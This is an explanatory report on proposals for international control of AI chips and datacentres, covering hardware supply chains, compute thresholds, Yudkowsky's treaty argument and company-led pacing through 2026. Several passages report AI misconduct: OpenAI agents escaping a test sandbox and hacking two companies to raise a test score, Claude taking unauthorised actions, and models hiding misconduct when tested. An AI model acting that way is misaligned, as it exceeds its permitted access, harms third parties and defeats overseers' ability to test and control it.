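# International control of the chips and datacentres used for frontier AI

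## AI chips, datacentres and how computation is counted

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, using specialised processors that very few factories can make and buildings that can draw as much electricity as a small city. Because this hardware is scarce and hard to hide, some researchers and campaigners have proposed that states control it by treaty, roughly as they control the material for nuclear weapons. They argue that whoever governs the chips can decide how fast AI develops, or whether it develops further. Others think such a treaty would fail, or that companies and national governments can deal with AI's dangers without one.

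Proponents of international control consider loss of control the gravest danger. People might build AI that far outperforms them at every cognitive task (superintelligence), find that it pursues aims they never intended, and be unable to stop it. Misuse is possible even without superintelligence, if a model helps someone who wants to do harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives biological and cyber attacks as examples. Rivalry between states makes both dangers worse. A government that slows down alone risks giving a competitor a military or economic lead, so each has a reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. A government that thinks its rival is about to pull decisively ahead may also act rashly.

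### Training, inference and the machines that do both

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and the same chips can do either.

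An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used in AI. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same operation at once, whereas a laptop's main processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than consumer processors, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The essay puts the price of Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, at about $30,000.

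One chip could not train a frontier model in a human lifetime. Engineers therefore mount chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and link the racks with fast cables and switches into a cluster that works on a single job. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips exchange results constantly, so one slow link delays them all. Nvidia earns 15 to 20 per cent of its datacentre revenue from this networking equipment, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

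Running one copy of a model takes much less hardware than training it, but running many copies can take a lot. OpenAI split its compute (the computation it uses, or the hardware that supplies it) about evenly in 2025 between running models, known as inference, and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that counted only final training runs would miss most of such a company's computation.

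An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but a whole AI datacentre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips because servers, network and cooling also need electricity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. That comes to somewhat over a kilowatt for each H100, about what an average American home uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. Nearly all of this power becomes heat, which must be removed as fast as it is produced or the chips fail. At 10 megawatts, that already takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. OpenAI reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from about 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.5 million American homes.

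### Counting operations

The unit for measuring a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A FLOP total describes a whole run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) describes the speed of a machine. The two are easy to confuse and the relation between them is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

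No chip runs at its rated peak for long, so it does fewer useful operations than the peak implies. An H100 can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format, but it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If it manages half of that rate, 5 × 10^14, then 100,000 H100s together do 5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days.

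A developer willing to wait can do the same work with fewer chips. The times below use the same assumption and ignore any losses from joining more chips together.

| Total computation | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 years | 231 days | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 63 years | 6.3 years | 231 days |

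The H100 is no longer the newest chip, and many datacentres hold a mixture, so analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents to add them together. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications, and real performance can differ. It is good enough for rough totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and its *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five large American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute.

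### Who makes the chips

A chip begins as a disc of silicon, a wafer. The factory, or fab, lays down a thin film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it, develops the pattern and etches away the excess, then repeats the cycle for the next layer. The whole process can take six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. ASML is a Dutch company that makes the machines for the projection step, lithography, and this step sets how small the features on a chip can be. The governing formula is the Rayleigh criterion:

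smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers everything else the engineers can improve. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so λ/NA is about 143 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 41 nanometres. With k₁ equal, an EUV machine prints features less than a third the size of those from a DUV machine. A fab without EUV can partly make up the difference by exposing one layer several times through different masks, but this adds steps and spoils more chips.

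ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. Export controls, national rules restricting sales abroad, limit China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, and Chinese firms are trying to build their own. A Shanghai company has begun mass-producing DUV machines for delivery to Chinese chipmakers in 2026, according to an unnamed source cited by The Straits Times (2026) in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*.

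A Chinese EUV machine looks much further off. The startup Langdao Silex has unveiled a prototype of one component, the light source, and promises to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled that China announced a DUV machine some years ago and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. His remark is also a reason to be slightly sceptical of the DUV news until the new machines produce chips.

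The next bottleneck is in Taiwan, where TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took 73 per cent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. A separate count reported by Focus Taiwan gave Samsung of South Korea 5.9 per cent and SMIC of China 5.4 per cent. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including the cheap, older ones used in cars and appliances. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the advanced processes that AI chips need, according to Epoch AI.

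TSMC also dominates packaging, the stage that joins the finished processor to its memory. Its method, CoWoS, places the two side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of chips stacked vertically so that they can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only three companies supply it in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and the American firm Micron 18, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may have moved ahead in the third quarter, according to an estimate the investment bank Bernstein made from Korean export data, reported in Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). The Chinese firm CXMT has raised its share of the ordinary memory market from 4 to 10 per cent in a year but does not yet appear in Counterpoint's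 HBM ranking.

Limits on packaging and HBM would restrict AI chips with less effect on other products than limits on wafers. The four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, which a cap on wafers would also affect. The same four designers took 80 to 85 per cent of CoWoS packaging output, even after TSMC had expanded it, and nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025, so a cap on HBM would fall almost entirely on AI. The United States has already restricted HBM sales to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls all but closed that market.

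The designers are the last link in the supply chain, and most own no fabs. Nvidia accounted for about 65 per cent of the H100-equivalents that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google had roughly 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon about 5 per cent each, and Huawei, the only Chinese company among the five, 3 per cent. Leading positions in design are probably less secure than those elsewhere in the chain. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*, an analyst at KB Securities forecasts that Google will buy nearly as much HBM as Nvidia in 2027. But a new designer still has to buy from TSMC and the three memory makers, so competition among designers does little to make the supply chain as a whole less concentrated.

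### Why control the hardware

AI progress also depends on software, data and ideas. A government could try to restrict these too, but they are much harder to control than chips. Trained models and training data are stored as files, which anyone who obtains them can copy at almost no cost. Employees who leave a company can remember its algorithms. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people can advance AI algorithms, but acknowledges that a cautious count could be far higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

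A chip can be in only one place and its buyer cannot copy it, so anyone who wants more chips depends on the companies that make and sell them, and a seller can refuse. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $300 million at the price above and need 10 megawatts while running, so a purchase on that scale tends to leave evidence such as invoices, building work and a power connection. An inspector cannot tell from this evidence what the chips are computing. The category of AI chips also has no sharp boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to dedicated AI chips and leave open whether enough ordinary graphics cards could do the same job.

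### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a quantity of computation above which a legal duty or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and places extra obligations on its developer. Legislators use computation as a proxy for risk because a developer has to book chips before a training run and so knows roughly how much computation it will take. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and by the time tests are possible someone may have stolen or released it. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and they cost so much that a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

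Thresholds can limit either total FLOP or FLOP/s. A limit on total FLOP restricts the computation used to train one model, however long training takes. A limit on FLOP/s restricts the size of the cluster, which an inspector can check without knowing anything about the training run. Some treaty proposals use both.

It is still unclear how well the amount of computation used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof that a model took fewer than some number of operations would not show that the limit achieves its purpose, which needs a separate argument. Treaty drafters also disagree on the number. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, in which the level above which training would be illegal ranges from 10^24 FLOP (a thousand H100s running for three weeks) to 10^27 FLOP (a hundred thousand running for most of a year). *If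 Anyone Builds It* treats this uncertainty as a reason to stop almost all AI research and development. Because better algorithms get more out of each operation, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold would have to come down over time to keep covering the same dangers.

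## The argument that only international law can stop dangerous AI development

The best-known case for putting AI chips under a treaty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that only a worldwide ban enforced by states can stop someone from building a superintelligence that kills everyone. He thinks local bans, the closure of single companies, and violence against the people involved would all fail.

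### From 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky first argued this to a wide audience three years earlier. In March 2023 he refused to sign an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), his essay for TIME magazine, called the pause better than nothing but far too little, since making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computation used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, and he was still defending that line against misquotation in 2026.

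The 2026 essay describes a somewhat milder arrangement. States would gather the expensive AI chips into a limited number of datacentres and allow their use only under international supervision, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Most of the essay argues that no lesser measure would work.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky wrote a polemic and did not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

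1. A superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere. If Iceland were the only country to allow datacentres, a superintelligence built there could still kill people in a city that had banned them.
2. No researcher, executive or company is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies.
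3. Chips are the limiting resource, and companies want more of them than Nvidia can supply. Chips that one company gives up therefore go to another.
4. Stopping part of the research delays the disaster without making it smaller. If 5 per cent of AI research stopped today, everyone would still die, slightly later.
5. Only states acting together can impose a rule that holds everywhere.

He concludes that only international law, with states' force behind it, can prevent the disaster. The fifth premise is mostly implicit in the essay.

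The argument rests on the belief that superintelligence would be lethal. Yudkowsky argues that developers do not understand the systems they train, that methods which control weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and that a system might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. A reader who rejects all this can still accept the second and third premises, which are claims about the markets for labour and chips, but the other premises need closer examination.

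### Does a danger everywhere need a law everywhere?

Yudkowsky has a rule of thumb for who should regulate a product. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the choice to them. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he would let a city or country decide. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks countries should regulate it by treaty.

The argument also applies to harms short of extinction. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus in one country would threaten people in others, and Yudkowsky adds that a city which drives out an AI company does not even protect its own residents' jobs. But a treaty can tolerate fewer exceptions when the danger is extinction. An agreement covering nine-tenths of the world's AI chips might prevent many cyberattacks, but it would fail completely if one superintelligence were enough to kill everyone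 and the remaining tenth of the chips were enough to build it.

Still, a ban can be effective in a country that has never agreed to it. Iceland would have to buy its chips abroad, from the very few companies that make them. Yudkowsky says that when the backers of a national ban on new datacentres asked for his opinion, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a datacentre in another country. They later added a provision to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. That provision would be national law, yet it would be quite effective against Iceland. It would be much less effective against China, which designs and makes some AI chips of its own. So the need for a treaty comes mainly from the few countries that could supply themselves and from chips already sold.

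### Replaceable people and scarce chips

The claim about Hassabis is plausible because it concerns one man acting alone. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Hassabis, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all said that AI is very dangerous. She asks why the four could not agree to pause together and then win over whoever else they needed, including China's leader. Her post consists largely of questions, and she offers no evidence that such a pact would hold. But she has found a gap in the argument, because even if each leader is replaceable while the others carry on, all four might succeed if they stopped at once.

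Events in September 2026 tested this argument a little. Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* points out that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down whenever they liked. But they were competing with one another, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. In his own plan, Amodei asks the American government to help the companies coordinate. This is decent evidence for Yudkowsky's argument, because even the people best placed to slow down voluntarily wanted a government involved.

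Yudkowsky accepts that losing an individual researcher could cause a short delay. If the person about to make the next discovery died, he says, a few months might pass before someone else made a different one. One commenter on the essay doubts that the best researchers are even that easy to replace, because Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have spent enormous sums without catching the leaders.

The claim about chips seems stronger. While demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, the collapse of one AI company changes who owns the chips but leaves the total about the same. The new owner may not use them for research, though. Running models for customers already takes much of OpenAI's computation, and another company might use the chips more for that and less for training. The claim would also be weaker if several large buyers withdrew together. Five American companies hold most of the world's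 AI compute, so losing two or three of them could end the shortage, and Nvidia would then have reason to order fewer chips from TSMC.

### What a short delay is worth

Most campaigns do some good even if they only partly succeed. Yudkowsky gives the example of coal, where blocking one power station means less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He thinks AI is different because the harm would be a single event that kills everybody. Stopping 5 per cent of the research would delay that event by less than 5 per cent, since research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

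This premise depends more than the others on superintelligence being lethal. Scams, cyberattacks and lost jobs come in large numbers, so preventing some of them is worthwhile, just as blocking one power station is. Even if superintelligence would be lethal, the premise holds only if nobody would use the extra time to prevent the disaster.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that superintelligence is five years away and that progress slows by the full 5 per cent. It then arrives after 5 / 0.95 = 5.26 years, about three months late. Suppose also that each year brings a 10 per cent chance that states agree on an effective ban or that researchers learn to control such a system. The probability that this first happens during the extra three months is

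0.9^5 − 0.9^5.26 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected saving of roughly 130 million lives. Both inputs are invented, and Yudkowsky would expect a shorter delay. But the result is zero only if rescue is impossible, and he does not believe that, or he would have had no reason to write the essay. In 2023 he had also called a six-month pause an improvement on no pause.

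The argument for slowing AI without stopping it depends on extra time being valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI capabilities should grow slowly enough for work on preventing the risks to keep up. He thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), they could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

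The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in very thick fog. Slowing to 50 km/h does not remove the danger, he says, so the driver has to stop. He later decided that 50 had been too generous, because he thought Amodei's offer to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones was more like slowing to 85.

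The comparison depends on the fog. If the driver could see 50 metres ahead, a car doing 50 km/h would probably stop before the edge and one doing 90 would not. Amodei wants outside evaluators to check models as they improve, so he must think that people can see some distance ahead. Yudkowsky thinks the latest models often know when someone is testing them and may hide misconduct, and he expects much more capable ones to hide it better. If he is right about that, a modest slowdown adds little safety by itself, though it could still allow time for a treaty.

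### Lawful force and private violence

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Yudkowsky published his essay within days, in answer to people who say that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone must, to be consistent, favour violence.

He opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and he accepts that his own proposal is also a call for force. He cares about whether people can predict the force and avoid it. In a well-run state, force comes from a short list of known sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn, and someone who pays their taxes can expect the police to leave them alone. Even under an unjust law that takes two-thirds of a harvest, a peasant knows how to stay out of prison. Nobody can plan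 in this way around a stranger with a petrol bomb. Between countries, the same principle would require the great powers to say in advance exactly what they would do to a state that broke the ban, up to and including military action.

A Russian commenter found the distinction hard to recognise, writing that Russia's laws are so broad that everybody breaks some of them, which lets the authorities punish whomever they choose. Yudkowsky limits his description to high-functioning states, but a worldwide ban would also have to operate in other states, where a law about chips could give the police another pretext for punishing people.

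Yudkowsky argues that private violence would fail because the people and chips involved are replaceable. If an attacker killed an executive or ruined a company, other companies would buy the chips and carry on. He compares such violence to killing puppies because one's child has terminal cancer, which would not cure the child however certain the diagnosis. Violence also damages the cause by frightening the public and the politicians whose support a law needs. Yudkowsky says that statistics favour nonviolent movements but cites none. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones do not, but warned that the studies are coarse. Another suspected publication bias, since few academics would want to publish the opposite finding.

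Yudkowsky treats such attacks as wrong, and ends by hoping to save Altman along with everyone else, but he spends far more words on why they are useless. That emphasis is risky because the argument from futility relies on premises about replacement and delay, both of which have gaps, while the moral case against attacking people does not depend on them.

### How individuals can help to bring about a law

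Someone who cannot stop AI alone may still help pass a law that does. Yudkowsky does not deny this, and a conversation he had about datacentres apparently changed a bill. But his examples of futile action can suggest that all local action is pointless. Several commenters objected, and one argued that local restrictions accumulate and make it easier for other places to follow. Another replied that this depends on the action, because some local efforts help build a coalition for a global agreement, while others, especially violence, make such a coalition harder to build.

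Some people at AI companies may have brought a law closer by speaking out, even though they are replaceable in Yudkowsky's sense. If a researcher leaves Anthropic, the company can hire another, and the pace of research hardly changes. But when Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 with a public warning, his post spread well beyond the AI world. Musicians shared it and politicians took notice, according to the writer Jasmine Sun in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Coxon's influence is hard to isolate, because Sun also points to anger about datacentres, the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and an open letter by AI company employees that month. The letter asked the American government to back an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*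 (2026) reports.

Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, accepts that a law is necessary, at least for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and asks where it would come from. He argues that better evidence will not move legislators to act unless inaction threatens their seats. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have favoured ending the embargo on Cuba than keeping it, yet it is still in place. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban chrysotile, one carcinogenic type, until 2024. AI is a harder case because experts disagree about the danger and the industry is spending heavily on elections. Kuperman therefore wants voters to replace politicians rather than persuade them, and promotes a presidential run by Dustin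 Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Kuperman's examples are good evidence that public support is not enough, but weaker evidence for his remedy, because he does not show that an electoral campaign would have changed those policies. A commenter argued that a 10 per cent chance of persuading whoever wins is better than a 1 per cent chance of electing an ally. Kuperman answered that a campaign can do both, because politicians notice an issue when a candidate wins attention with it. That seems right, but it only helps in countries with competitive elections, which China does not have.

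Other writers also think that effort should go into politics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society did, and concludes that advocacy now does more good than further research. The movement has been small for most of its history. By Transformer's count, at most a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 to demand an end to the AI race.

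### How narrow an agency's mandate should be

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* (2026), an essay written from a libertarian point of view, accepts that AI may require an international treaty and an agency to run it, but warns against giving the agency any other task. Its main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to prevent the spread of weapons. If activists used the IAEA to promote women's or gay rights in Iran, the essay argues, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming any more feminist. The essay's other example is climate policy. Countries that restrict carbon lose industry to countries that do not, much as chips move between AI companies, so a global agreement makes sense. But when campaigners such as Al Gore tied climate action to racial equality, sceptics concluded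 that carbon limits were a pretext for controlling the whole economy.

The advice is sensible, but the IAEA is an awkward example of a narrow mandate because, as the essay mentions, it also helps countries develop nuclear power. That help gives governments a reason to accept inspectors, and an AI agency might likewise need to offer its members something. The essay also demands that supporters of a treaty prove they are serious by agreeing to abolish some other central body, such as the American Social Security Administration. This does not follow from the earlier argument, since how the United States pays pensions has no bearing on whether inspectors can count chips.

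MIRI's draft passes at least the purpose part of the essay's test, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the draft's primary aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. But an agency with one aim can still have very wide powers, such as control of nearly all the world's advanced AI chips.

The politics of passing a treaty also make it harder to keep its mandate narrow. The coalition Sun describes formed because people worried about extinction found allies who were angry about datacentres and distrusted the companies. If those allies help pass a treaty, they may well want it to cover jobs and electricity bills too. Governments that might have accepted a ban on superintelligence would then have more reasons to refuse.

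## The case for action by individuals and companies

Yudkowsky treats the people and companies that build AI as replaceable, but Amodei helped to found Anthropic on nearly the opposite belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds. The risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can examine its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Very few companies make these decisions for the most capable models, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier. If so, changes in practice at those two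 companies could do a great deal of good without any treaty.

### The Race to the Top

In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes its rivals to copy it. He says the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Suppose Anthropic adopts some practice, and a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other companies the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Safety techniques can spread even more simply, because anybody can use one after a company publishes it.

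Yudkowsky argues that closing one company would achieve little, partly because researchers can easily change employers. Amodei thinks this freedom gives staff power over the companies that want to hire them.

His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he does not say which practices spread to which companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

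Embedded evaluators are a better-documented case. They are outsiders who work inside a company, with roughly an employee's access, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having them, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same, as Alberto reports. Zvi calls both commitments excellent but says neither company has given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, because protecting trade secrets makes it expensive and annoying. The practice spread, but in a weaker form than Anthropic had promised.

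A powerful customer can also push companies to give up limits on how their technology is used. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were then reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the military's pressure.

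Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, since a company has more influence over others when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are nowhere near good enough. The commentator Liron Shapira goes further, saying that Anthropic's participation "makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

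One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic with a hypothetical. If the chance that things go well is about 80 per cent when Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and only 60 per cent when somebody else does, Anthropic would make matters worse by stopping alone. The figures are illustrative, and they leave out Zvi's worry that Anthropic's presence speeds up its competitors. If Anthropic's withdrawal slowed the others enough to raise the chance from 60 to 85 per cent, it should withdraw. The disagreement is largely about how much Anthropic speeds up the others, which nobody has measured.

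### From the employees' letter to the White House

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

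Employees of the frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked for the government's help with a slowdown but did not promise to stop work themselves, and no company promised to slow down. In a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim and offered to contribute to work led by the government.

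Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it had slowed some of its work after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. It paused training in some environments while it added live monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards AI they might not be able to control, and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and that his online post had more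 than 115 million views by the next day. Anthropic's head of alignment conceded that the company does not yet have a clear way to align such powerful systems, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei made one firm promise, to admit embedded evaluators, and made the rest of his plan depend on other companies and governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Altman matched the promise on evaluators, while Musk and Hassabis only expressed support for the proposal. Within another day, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax".

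On 29 September, however, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out what each company promised:

- controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking
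- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The Accord has no legal force, though it says governments may later turn the steps into law. It does not limit how fast or how far anyone may develop AI. At the signing, Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins".

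### What caused what

During these ten weeks, employees may have influenced a chief executive, who may have influenced his rivals, who may in turn have influenced the president. The evidence varies a lot between these steps.

The evidence linking the letter to Amodei's essay is fairly good. Amodei had signed the letter. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic disclosed its pauses on 1 September, it mentioned the letter and said it would explain in the coming weeks how it meant to contribute. That was a week before Coxon resigned, so Anthropic was already planning to say something. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

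Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared, and he very probably affected how people received it. Alberto thinks Coxon's post brought worries about safety into the mainstream and so prepared an audience for Amodei. But the hack came before all of this. OpenAI disclosed it a week before the letter, so some of the signatories may have been reacting to it, although Sun recalls in the ChinaTalk discussion that the letter came first. Altman's remarks about pacing also followed the hack. A dangerous event may have done more to change minds than any one person did, although people with inside knowledge had to explain why it mattered.

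The last link, from Amodei's essay to Trump's change of position, is the weakest. Trump went from "hoax" to a signing ceremony in about two weeks, but no account of the ceremony shows that the essay was the reason. The Accord's outside auditor does resemble Amodei's evaluator, but the Accord leaves out slowing down, the main point of his essay. Trump could accept the audits without giving up anything in the race with China.

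### Pauses by single companies

Companies have delayed or withheld models to their own disadvantage. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. According to *The Deferral Trap*, it gave selected partners access instead so that defenders could prepare first. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June, in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

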